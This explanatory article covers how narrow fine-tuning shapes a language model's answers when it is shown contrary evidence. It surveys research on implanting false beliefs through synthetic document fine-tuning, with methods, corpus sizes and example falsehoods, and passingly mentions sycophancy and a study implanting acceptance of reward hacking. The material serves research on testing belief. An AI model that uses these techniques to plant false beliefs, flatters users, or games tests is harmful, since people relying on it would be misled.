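# How language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts respond to new evidence

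## Narrow fine-tuning and the question of new evidence

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is for any stretch of text. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text. They or their customers often train it further on a much smaller collection, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is narrow when the smaller collection covers one subject and all its texts reach the same conclusion. Such a collection is a narrow corpus, and the conclusion its texts share is the target conclusion. After narrow fine-tuning, a model will usually repeat the target conclusion when someone asks about the subject. Its response to evidence against that conclusion is harder to predict and even harder to interpret.

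In a hypothetical example, an engineering firm fine-tunes a language model on 2,000 short reports about one dam. The reports differ in date, author and detail, but all conclude that the dam is safe. Months later, an engineer pastes a new inspection report into a conversation with the model. The report describes cracks in the dam wall. The engineer asks whether the dam is safe, and the model answers that it is.

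A reader can't tell from that answer alone whether anything has gone wrong. They also need to know something about how the model produces answers.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps for each new token.

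A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the differences between scores, so the most likely token gains probability, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Entropy measures how spread out the resulting distribution is. It is the sum, over all tokens, of −p log₂ p, where p is a token's probability. With four tokens, it ranges from 0 bits, when one token has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The probabilities below are Jurafsky and Martin's, and the last column follows from them.

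| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Suppose that, when asked about the dam, the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, it would answer "safe" about 98 times in 100. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, it would answer "safe" every time. That consistency would come from the sampling setting rather than the model.

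### What fine-tuning changes

The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) by which it multiplies its inputs. Training sets these weights. At each position in a training text, the network computes its probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The training program averages the loss over many tokens and then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

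Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses text from the web, books and similar sources. For most models that people talk to, developers add further stages that train the model to follow instructions, produce the kinds of response people prefer and solve problems with checkable answers. The starting model is the result of this training, before the narrow fine-tuning.

Jurafsky and Martin explain that the simplest form of fine-tuning continues the pretraining procedure on new text, as though that text came at the end of the pretraining data. One full pass through the new text is an epoch, so three epochs on the dam corpus would take the model through each of the 2,000 reports three times. Suppose many of the reports end with "we conclude that the dam is safe". Each time training reaches "is" in that sentence, the next token is "safe", so the loss at that position keeps falling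 as the probability of "safe" rises towards 1. No report in the corpus lowers that probability. Jurafsky and Martin also point out that next-token training cannot enforce that a text is true, so the loss would fall in the same way if all 2,000 reports were wrong.

Fine-tuning need not alter every weight. A common shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on, the adapter. For a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

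W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows), the two small matrices together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the starting model and moves away from it only as training proceeds. The AI company Thinking Machines gives the intuition behind the method in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025): it seems wasteful to rewrite around a terabit of weights to store what a megabit or gigabit of new text can add. A narrow corpus sits at the small end of that range. There is a practical benefit for testing as well. Anyone who removes the adapter has the starting model back, and can put the same question to both.

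### Two routes into a model

The 2,000 reports shaped the model's weights during fine-tuning, while the inspection report is in the prompt, which is the text the network processes when it computes an answer. This text includes any standing instructions and the conversation so far.

Models can learn a good deal from a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This changes the network's temporary internal activity but not its weights, and when the conversation ends, Jurafsky and Martin write, "whatever was learned has vanished". If the engineer starts a new conversation the next morning and asks about the dam again, the model will no longer have the information about the cracks, even if it answered perfectly about them the day before. The 2,000 reports will still affect its answers.

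Information may not have the same effect in a prompt as it does when a model is fine-tuned on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) treats the two as separate modes of learning with different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to lead a learner to different inferences from the same data. It supplies the same controlled information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tests what the model can infer. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses information theory to put context and weights on a common scale, with the aim of choosing between them by measurement.

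The difference also limits what the model can use when the engineer asks the question. The inspection report is in the prompt word for word, but the 2,000 reports remain only as a change in the weights unless someone pastes them in too. A human expert with the reports on the desk could notice that, say, 1,900 of them restate a single survey, and count those as roughly one piece of evidence. The fine-tuning loss has no term for whether a report adds new evidence, so it falls with each repetition regardless.

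### Four readings of an unmoved answer

The model still answers that the dam is safe after the engineer pastes in the report on the cracks. This may be a correct response to the evidence, because some cracks in concrete are harmless and a long record of sound reports should count in favour of safety. Suppose the record justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the dam is safe, and a crack report of this kind is five times as likely for an unsafe dam as for a safe one. The odds should then drop to 99 to 5, a probability of about 95 per cent. A model that went from 99 to 95 per cent would have responded correctly to the report and would still answer "safe".

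The model may instead be reciting its training texts. A model is overfitted when it fits its training texts so closely that its predictions on other texts get worse. (Researchers sometimes overfit a model on purpose, until the training loss is almost zero, and call this hyperfitting.) An overfitted dam model would answer the engineer's question with the last line of a report it was trained on, whether the inspection report described a hairline crack or a breach in the wall.

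The model may instead have undergone mode collapse, in which its possible answers narrow to one or a few, so that repeated samples agree even at an ordinary temperature. This need not involve any copying. A collapsed model might word each answer differently, in sentences that appear in none of the 2,000 reports, but still call the dam safe every time, and it might well call a different dam safe too.

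Finally, the model may make a confident error, which is a wrong answer given with high probability or in assured words. Unlike recitation and collapse, a confident error depends partly on the actual condition of the dam. Sampling from the model can't establish one, because someone has to check whether the wall is sound.

These readings do not exclude one another. Overfitting concerns how a model predicts text outside its training set, mode collapse concerns the spread of its answers, and confident error concerns whether the answer is true. A single model can easily show all three if it recites the last line of a report in every sample while the dam is failing. A model could also give the reports and the cracks their proper weight and still be confidently wrong, if someone had falsified the reports. Only weighing and reciting are in tension. If a model would have given the same answer, in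 the same words and with the same probability, whatever the inspection report contained, it is hard to see in what sense it weighed the report.

Treating a changed answer as the goal would also be a mistake. Language models often agree with users who are factually wrong, as Jurafsky and Martin note in their discussion of sycophancy. A model that changed its verdict whenever anyone mentioned cracks would be no more useful to the engineer than one that never changed it.

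### "Belief" as a pattern of behaviour

The word "belief" is useful here as long as it describes a pattern of behaviour. A model believes a statement, in this sense, if it answers, reasons and acts as if the statement were true. A model that believes the dam is safe would therefore do more than say "safe" when asked. It would set little aside for a breach if asked to draft an emergency budget for the valley, and it would let the reservoir fill if asked to plan the spring water levels.

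The behavioural sense of belief is well established in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts representationalism, on which a believer must have an inner representation of the right kind, with dispositionalism, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. On interpretationism, a related view that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made prominent, we can ascribe a belief to a system when doing so captures the pattern in its behaviour. Representationalists can accept that behaviour is good evidence of belief, but they deny that it is all there is to belief.

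Researchers who test language models have mostly judged belief by behaviour, or at least started there. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) look at whether a model endorses a statement, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, and they say their argument does not require settling whether models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a statistical test. They give a model many different prompts about the same uncertain fact, infer a single number from some of its responses, and check how well that number predicts the rest. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires more than behaviour, and proposes four criteria for an internal representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also combine behaviour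 with internal evidence, in a measure they call belief depth. They use it to judge statements implanted by methods such as synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that treat a statement as true.

Researchers disagree about whether models believe anything in a fuller sense. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the dam model's "safe" has no literal meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein set out to rebut several sceptical arguments, including the one that a system with only text as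 input cannot understand prompts about the outside world, though they grant that the data on models' dispositions to act are not decisive. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over what models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Experiments on a dam corpus are unlikely to resolve those disagreements, but the engineer does not need to resolve them to check whether the model's budget and water plan change after the inspection report.

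Still, the behavioural sense of belief is hard to apply when a model is given new evidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but finds it hard to apply because a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If the engineer's model had switched to "unsafe", it might have revised its estimate because of the cracks, or it might have gone along with a prompt that read like the opening of a disaster story. Chalmers's account adds a further complication, since he holds that people are best understood as talking to an entity tied to one conversation's memory, rather than to the model in the abstract. On that view, the entity in the conversation that mentions the cracks and the entity in a new conversation that doesn't could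 differ about the dam, even though both run on the same weights.

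## What a one-conclusion corpus teaches and how to check it

Before the engineer shows the dam model a report on cracks, someone should find out how training on the 2,000 agreeing reports changed it. Part of the answer follows from the loss and holds for any corpus whose texts all reach the same conclusion. The rest requires experiments, and researchers have now run a good number, mostly with statements they knew to be false.

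### What the loss rewards

Call the target conclusion C, and suppose for simplicity that it is a single token, such as "safe". The loss at that position, −ln p(C), falls towards zero as training raises the logit of C, which is the score the network gives it before softmax. If z is that logit, the slope of the loss is

∂(−ln p(C)) / ∂z = −(1 − p(C))

The slope has a size of 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, 0.1 at 0.9, and 0.01 at 0.99. It never reaches zero, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary at least a little probability. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to be more confident. If each step raises the logit in proportion to the slope, going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about ten times as many steps as going from 0.9 to 0.99. Real training is messier, since one weight affects many logits and common training programs rescale the slopes, but the direction is the same. The model's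 odds in favour of the dam rise from 99:1 to 999:1 because of extra passes through the same reports, without anyone inspecting the wall again.

The loss also gives no credit for reading the evidence. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If E is the evidence that a report describes, then

I(E; C) = H(C) − H(C | E)

where H(C) is the entropy of the conclusion across the corpus and H(C | E) is the entropy that remains once the evidence is known. All 2,000 reports conclude "safe", so H(C) is zero and the mutual information is zero too. A network that ignores everything about the wall can predict the verdict perfectly.

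In a different corpus, 200 of the 2,000 reports might conclude "unsafe", with the described condition of the wall always determining the verdict. H(C) would be about 0.47 bits. A network that doesn't use the description can't get its average loss on the verdict below about 0.33 nats, while one that uses it can get close to zero. Training on this corpus would therefore favour using the description, unlike training on the original corpus.

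If the dam model responds to cracks at all, it must have learned to do so before fine-tuning. This is quite possible, because the starting model was trained on a great deal of text in which cracks in a dam mean trouble, and the argument above doesn't imply that fine-tuning removes what it learned from that text.

Such a corpus can still teach a model something about evidence if some of the reports raise an objection and dismiss it. Suppose the starting model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 after a clean inspection and 0.3 after an inspection that found cracks. If both reports conclude "safe", the slopes are 0.1 and 0.7, so the report with the cracks pushes the logit of "safe" up seven times as hard. The stronger push therefore comes in the context where the starting model was less likely to reach that conclusion. The mutual information is still zero, but the model learns to follow talk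 of cracks with a finding of safety. Anyone who plans to test the model with contrary evidence should count the training texts that mention such evidence and note how they treat it.

### Building a corpus on purpose

A firm that fine-tunes on its own reports uses existing texts, but researchers studying an implanted conclusion usually generate their own corpus, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Slocum and colleagues began with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the chosen statement is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then proposed types of document that world might contain, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific ideas for each type. It wrote the documents, then criticised and revised them. For each statement, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million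 tokens in all, at a cost of around $80.

To keep the model from bringing up the subject all the time, the researchers mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. They mask the tag, or leave it out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. Because the tag is still in the input, the model comes to associate the new material with text that is absent from normal conversation. The researchers then train a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the mixture, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Their main starting model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta.

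The method has changed little since. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea yields one to ten documents.

Slocum's team sorted their 24 false statements by how hard they expected each to be to implant.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its BRICS application in January 2025 |
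| Events before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The safety of an obscure dam belongs near the top of this table. The starting model was probably trained on little text about it, and most dams are safe.

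### What decides whether the conclusion takes hold

The number of documents matters up to a point. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the models typically began to side with the false statement between 2,000 and 10,000. For egregious statements, agreement kept rising beyond that range. The dam corpus, with 2,000 reports, is at the bottom of the range, but repetition can make up for a small corpus. When the researchers kept the length of training fixed but used only 2,000 distinct documents, so that the model saw each about twenty times, it sided with the more plausible statements about as often as before. For one egregious statement, the share of open-ended answers that agreed with it fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

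A statement's plausibility to the starting model predicts much of how far the model believes it after fine-tuning. The researchers gave the starting model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and recorded the log-probability of the false one. Across the 24 statements, this number accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in most measures of later belief (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted belief less well. This suggests that anyone with a narrow corpus can start with a quick check, recording the log-probability of the target conclusion before any fine-tuning.

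Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing all names and institutions, made little difference to how well the model adopted the statement, though such changes would matter to a human reader. Realism mattered much less than whether the documents agreed with the universe context and stated it directly.

The researchers put a line at the top of every document warning that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both disclaimers weakened belief in egregious statements but, most surprisingly, had little or no effect on the others. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and called the document false. But during training, they either did not apply that judgement or applied it and absorbed the content anyway.

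Training the model to pretend did work. The researchers used synthetic conversations instead of documents. Each began with a list of false facts, labelled as false, and an instruction to act as if they were true. Once the researchers removed this opening, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same approach worked less well with documents, though it still blocked the egregious statements. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the updates went into a part of the model that handles role-play, leaving its ordinary answers unchanged. The slope of the loss may also have contributed. With the false facts and the instruction to pretend in its context, the model already gives the false answer a high probability, so 1 − p is small and there is little left to learn.

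Each of these corpora is internally consistent. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of false text instead. They continued pretraining four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 well-known subjects, in styles from social media captions to academic prose. In the false texts, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and the striped relative of the horse is an okapi instead of a zebra. When 10 per cent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer between 21 and 28 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, most did so more than 60 per cent of the time, and at 90 or 100 per cent the rate was between 79 and 91 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to the false texts. The model with 3 billion weights resisted best, and the largest gave false answers most often when nearly all the text was false.

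Ambiguous answers also became rarer as the share of false text rose, falling from 35 to 15 per cent in the model with 3 billion weights. Churina and colleagues take this to mean that the training overwrites the original fact instead of creating doubt about it. Their comparison of question formats fits that interpretation poorly, because direct questions could still retrieve the fact. Fill-in-the-blank and true-or-false questions produced the false answer when only 10 per cent of the text was false, but a direct question kept producing the true answer until all of the text was false.

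The researchers also looked inside the network and found evidence for the same conclusion. They used the logit lens, a technique that converted the activity at each layer into a preference between the two answers. In the zebra example, the corrupted model favoured "zebra" in the early layers, as an earlier, healthier version did, but switched to "okapi" around layer 9. In an example about the fastest animal, the correct preference lasted until the final layers. These are only two examples, but in both the true answer was still present partway through the computation.

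### Repeating a conclusion and using it

A model can learn to produce a sentence without learning to use it. This matters when testing the model with contrary evidence, because if the dam model has only learned to write "safe" at the end of a report, it has no view about the wall that the cracks could contradict.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the difference with invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained Qwen3 models on each fact in one of two ways. Repeated statement training used the same sentence many times in two fixed formats. Varied example training used 24 different texts about the fact, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge.

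The researchers then asked new questions that required the model to recall the fact, apply it, combine it with other knowledge, or say how it differs from what people would expect. For example, they asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model got credit only for answering correctly, in this case that the container would melt. Under lenient grading, it also got credit for stating the fact without answering the question. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy gap, and a large gap means the model can state the fact but can't use it.

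Training on repeated statements left a gap of 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for varied examples. This held for models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and for both LoRA and full fine-tuning of the smaller model. Increasing the repetitions from 24 steps to 192 kept recall high but did not consistently improve performance on the harder questions. When O'Neill's team trained on 24 varied prompts limited to recalling and paraphrasing the fact, the gap still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the varied examples did not work only by giving away the answers.

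Slocum and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to write them, with plain paraphrases of the universe context as the least varied case. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but with more variety the models made much more use of the statement in tasks and in reasoning about its consequences. Direct questions are therefore a poor way to detect the difference. Two dam models could both answer "safe" every time, though only one might be able to use that answer to plan the spring water levels. The variety in the dam reports is promising, but if they all end in the same stock sentence, the conclusion itself doesn't vary.

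The training method also affects how well a model retains earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in sequence, merging each update into the weights before starting the next, then tested the first nineteen under strict grading. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements of each fact, and 46 per cent when trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent. The team also tried distillation, which trains the model to match the predictions of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. Retention with this method was between 13 and 31 per cent, depending on the version.

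In a further experiment, how well the model learned a fact did not explain whether the fact survived. The researchers trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, choosing the type of training separately for the first fact and for the later ones. The table gives the strict accuracy on the first fact at the end of training.

| First fact learned from | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
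|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of the first fact by 37.6 points on average. Changing how the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. If the engineering firm later fine-tunes its dam model on a bridge, the model's ability to answer questions about the dam will depend largely on the bridge corpus.

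A model can retain traces of a fact it seems to have lost. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, the log-probability of the original sentence typically kept about 69 per cent of its increase from training. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so interference from newer facts was at least part of the problem.

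The advantage of variety may partly be an advantage of smaller updates, because repeating one sentence moved the weights further than varied examples did, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Even with varied training, the model's average score on a set of general test questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent after twenty facts. But it could still use what it read, answering 77.4 per cent of the harder questions correctly when the researchers put the facts back into the prompt. That last test is worth repeating before any experiment with contrary evidence, because a model that can no longer use an uncontroversial fact from its prompt will also fail to use a report on cracks, for reasons unrelated to the dam.

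### Checks to run before showing any evidence

Every check below needs a baseline, which means running it on the starting model as well.

The most informative check is whether the model uses the conclusion when nobody asks about it. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three ways. Their example is the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They gave the model a practical task in which the claim matters, such as writing the code for a smart oven. They asked about consequences without mentioning the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its temperatures. They also asked for Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few assumptions) of quantities such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which the claim affects because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better.

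SDF models did well on all three, except with egregious statements. One model had learned that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels based on the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked it to fix a failing trading algorithm, it built the effect into its design and cited the invented scientist credited with discovering it. Models trained only on English documents also gave the implanted answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

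For the dam, the tester could ask for an insurance estimate or an evacuation plan for the valley, without mentioning the condition of the wall. The tester could also check neighbouring statements with known relations to the target. If the model has learned that the dam is safe, it should give a higher probability to "the operator will renew its licence this year", a lower probability to the negation, and the same probability as before to a statement about an unrelated railway. The railway statement matters as much as the licence one because it can show whether the model has become more optimistic about everything, which would mean it has learned something broader than the safety of one dam. If only the target sentence has changed in probability, the conclusion may not be connected to the rest of what the model has learned.

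**Mentions in unrelated answers.** Narrow fine-tuning tends to make a model bring up its training subject in unrelated answers. One of Slocum's models had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model like this might mention Relyvrio as an example when asked what to consider in choosing a healthcare policy career. The web pages and the masked tag greatly reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them. Training on fewer synthetic documents also reduced them, but it weakened belief as well.

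A high rate of mentions shows that a subject has become prominent for a model, but not that the model treats statements about it as true. The researchers told their models that someone had recently trained them on false information and asked what it was. They also asked the same question about true information. The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases. In a test with contrary evidence, a model that brings up its dam reports at every opportunity may therefore seem to be defending them even if it is not.

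**Truth probes.** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations. Researchers record the activations for many statements they know to be true or false and look for a direction that separates the two kinds. They can then check which side the target conclusion falls on. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF usually made the false statement look true to the probe and the original fact look false, again except for the egregious statements.

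A standard probe can't distinguish the effect of fine-tuning from that of prompting, so it doesn't provide the direct access to belief that behavioural tests lack. A model that was only prompted with persuasive instructions also represented the false statement as true, yet it stopped endorsing the statement under pressure.

So the researchers built a stricter version. They implanted 20 false and 20 true statements into one smaller model, added 20 statements it had not trained on, and searched for any direction that separated true from false across all 60. For each statement, they trained the probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all of those about events after the model's training data ended. But catching a statement doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers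 examined one of these probes, they found that it responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise.

Fine-tuning can change the direction that a probe uses to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares probes from before and after a type of training that makes models behave badly in general. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, where 1 means identical. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, and anyone testing a narrow corpus should do the same. They also acknowledge that a probe may track something related to truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is, instead of truth itself. This would be a serious problem here because a narrow corpus is designed to make its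 conclusion more likely.

Their main result still shows why a probe is useful. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure, such as Darwin, it passed as that figure 98 per cent of the time. Yet the probe's score for false claims that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones. Training that caused general misbehaviour raised the score for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. The small shift from role-play agrees well with what happened when Slocum's team trained a model to pretend. A corpus of conversations in which an in-house expert assures people that the dam is safe might likewise teach the model to play the expert.

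**Traces in activation differences.** The last check works without asking the model about the dam. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At each of the first few tokens, they subtracted the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. They inserted the average difference into a prompt to see which words the model predicted. They also added it to the model's activations while it wrote, which pushes the output further in the direction of the fine-tuning. A model trained on false baking advice produced words such as "culinary", and it answered a request for a joke with something resembling a baking manual.

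To measure how readable these traces are, the team gave them to another language model and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. This model, which could also ask the models five questions, identified the general subject for 91 per cent of 33 fine-tuned models. The best competitor could ask 50 questions but had no access to the traces, and succeeded for 39 per cent.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with those of the starting model. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary web text got better in two of them. The third had changed so much that any replacement disrupted it. These results are roughly what we would expect from the mutual information argument. When every training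 text shares a subject and a conclusion, a constant push in that direction lowers the loss on all of them, and the network need not learn when the push is appropriate. Mixing in web text weakened the traces considerably, even at one web page for every ten training documents, although in one small model it also weakened the implanted belief.

A strong trace in the dam model would be a reason for concern about the next stage, because if fine-tuning has added a constant push towards "dam" and "safe", that push will also be present when the model processes the text about the cracks.

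### When the checks disagree

These checks don't always give the same result, and some of the differences seem to depend on the kind of conclusion the corpus teaches. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares two kinds of training. Models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations changed their answers to political questions. The effect weakened as the questions moved away from politics, but the training also changed how the models behaved on a task that tests for gender bias. Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis expressed different sentiments when asked directly, but behaved the same on practical tasks.

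Differences between the tasks may explain why this result appears to contradict Slocum's, where synthetic documents did affect practical tasks. An oven program needs a temperature, and the implanted statement supplies one. An unfavourable view of the gig economy doesn't determine any particular step of a task in the same way. If this explanation is right, a verdict such as "the dam is safe" falls somewhere between the two, and its effect on practical tasks needs to be tested.

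The conclusion may not be the cause of the change. In Terry (2026), *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, one model learned to prefer coastal sports teams and another learned to prefer Southern ones. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed a lot from the starting model's, but mostly in the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Comparing each model only with the starting model would have attributed the change to its team preference, when which teams it preferred had little to do with it. The remedy is to train a second model on a mirror corpus, which for the dam would be 2,000 reports of the same style and length that all conclude the dam is unsafe. Any change that appears in both models is an effect of narrow fine-tuning in general, and only the difference between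 them can come from the verdict.

A model can also pass nearly every check and still not behave as the belief would predict. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted in a model the idea that exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score is acceptable. The model endorsed the idea when asked, applied it in related contexts and kept to it in debate. But when further training taught the model to exploit such flaws, it began to misbehave in many other ways, which should not have happened if it really regarded the practice as harmless. Documents that linked the practice to a particular style of moral reasoning, which was a new association, did shape the later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one.

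Fine-tuning on the dam corpus probably adds new associations more than it overrides old ones. The starting model had learned little about this dam, so the association between the dam and safety is mostly new. But the model had already learned that cracks in a dam are a warning sign, from far more text than 2,000 reports. That association may well have survived the fine-tuning, even in a model that passes every check of whether it believes the dam is safe.

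## Showing the model contrary evidence

In a test with contrary evidence, experimenters ask a model the same question with and without a text that counts against the target conclusion, then compare the answers. The engineer ran a rough version of this test by pasting in the inspection report, but one answer from one model after one text is very hard to interpret. To run a better version, experimenters should make most of their decisions before seeing any results.

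### Kinds of challenge

There are many ways to challenge a model's answer, and they carry very different amounts of information.

| Challenge | Example for the dam | Information about the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | "Are you sure? Other engineers disagree." | Almost none |
| Instruction to doubt | A notice that someone trained the model on false reports | None, only a reason to distrust the training |
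| Argument | "No dam of this age could be free of damage." | None that the model lacked before |
| Document | The inspection report with its conclusion | Findings and a verdict |
| Data | Crack widths and seepage rates | Findings without a verdict |

If a model says a dam is safe and a user questions this without giving evidence, the model may be right to keep its answer, as a competent engineer would. Keeping it after reading that seepage through the wall had tripled in a month would be far more worrying.

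A document can contain conclusions as well as data. If the inspection report ends by calling the dam unsafe, the model can change its answer by copying that conclusion. To find out whether the model still connects cracks with danger, as the starting model did, the tester should delete the conclusion and run the test again, so that the model has to infer the wall's condition from the crack widths and seepage rates.

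The timing of the evidence may matter too. If the engineer asks first and pastes the report afterwards, the model's answer of "safe" is already in the prompt, and the model may keep giving answers that agree with it. If the report comes first, the prompt contains no earlier answer, and it is easy to run both versions to compare them.

### Controls

The most important control is to give the original model, before fine-tuning, the same evidence and the same question. If its answer is also "safe" when it is given a report of hairline cracks in a dam, the fine-tuned model's "safe" is no sign that fine-tuning damaged its response to evidence.

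Another control replaces the evidence with a neutral passage of equal length. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers "safe" in 98 of 100 samples with no added text, and in 90 after the report on the cracks. If it also drops to 91 after an equally long passage about fish in the reservoir, nearly all of the change comes from having a long text in the prompt rather than from the evidence.

The tester also needs to show evidence in favour of the conclusion, because some models agree with whatever they read. This control works poorly on the fine-tuned model, which already answers "safe" 98 times in 100 and can hardly become more positive. The starting model's answers can shift further, as can those of a model trained on the mirror corpus of 2,000 "unsafe" reports. Supporting text can also reduce agreement. Slocum and colleagues took models that had learned a false statement through synthetic documents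 and added a prompt asserting the same statement. Agreement rose slightly for some of the plausible statements but fell significantly for the egregious ones.

Finally, the tester can give the starting model a prompt that asserts the conclusion, without fine-tuning it. This prompted model begins with much the same answer as the fine-tuned one, but because of text in the prompt instead of changed weights. The control is only fair if the prompt is persuasive, because any fine-tuned model would look firm compared with a weakly prompted one. Slocum's team had a language model write 20 prompts for each false statement, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They also tested a model explicitly told to pretend that the statement was true, which helps to distinguish belief from pretence.

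### The question and the judge

The answers are usually free text, so they have to be classified. Slocum and colleagues used another language model for this. They gave it descriptions of the true and false versions, along with the question and the answer, and it labelled the answer as agreeing with one version or as ambiguous. They left ambiguous answers out of the score.

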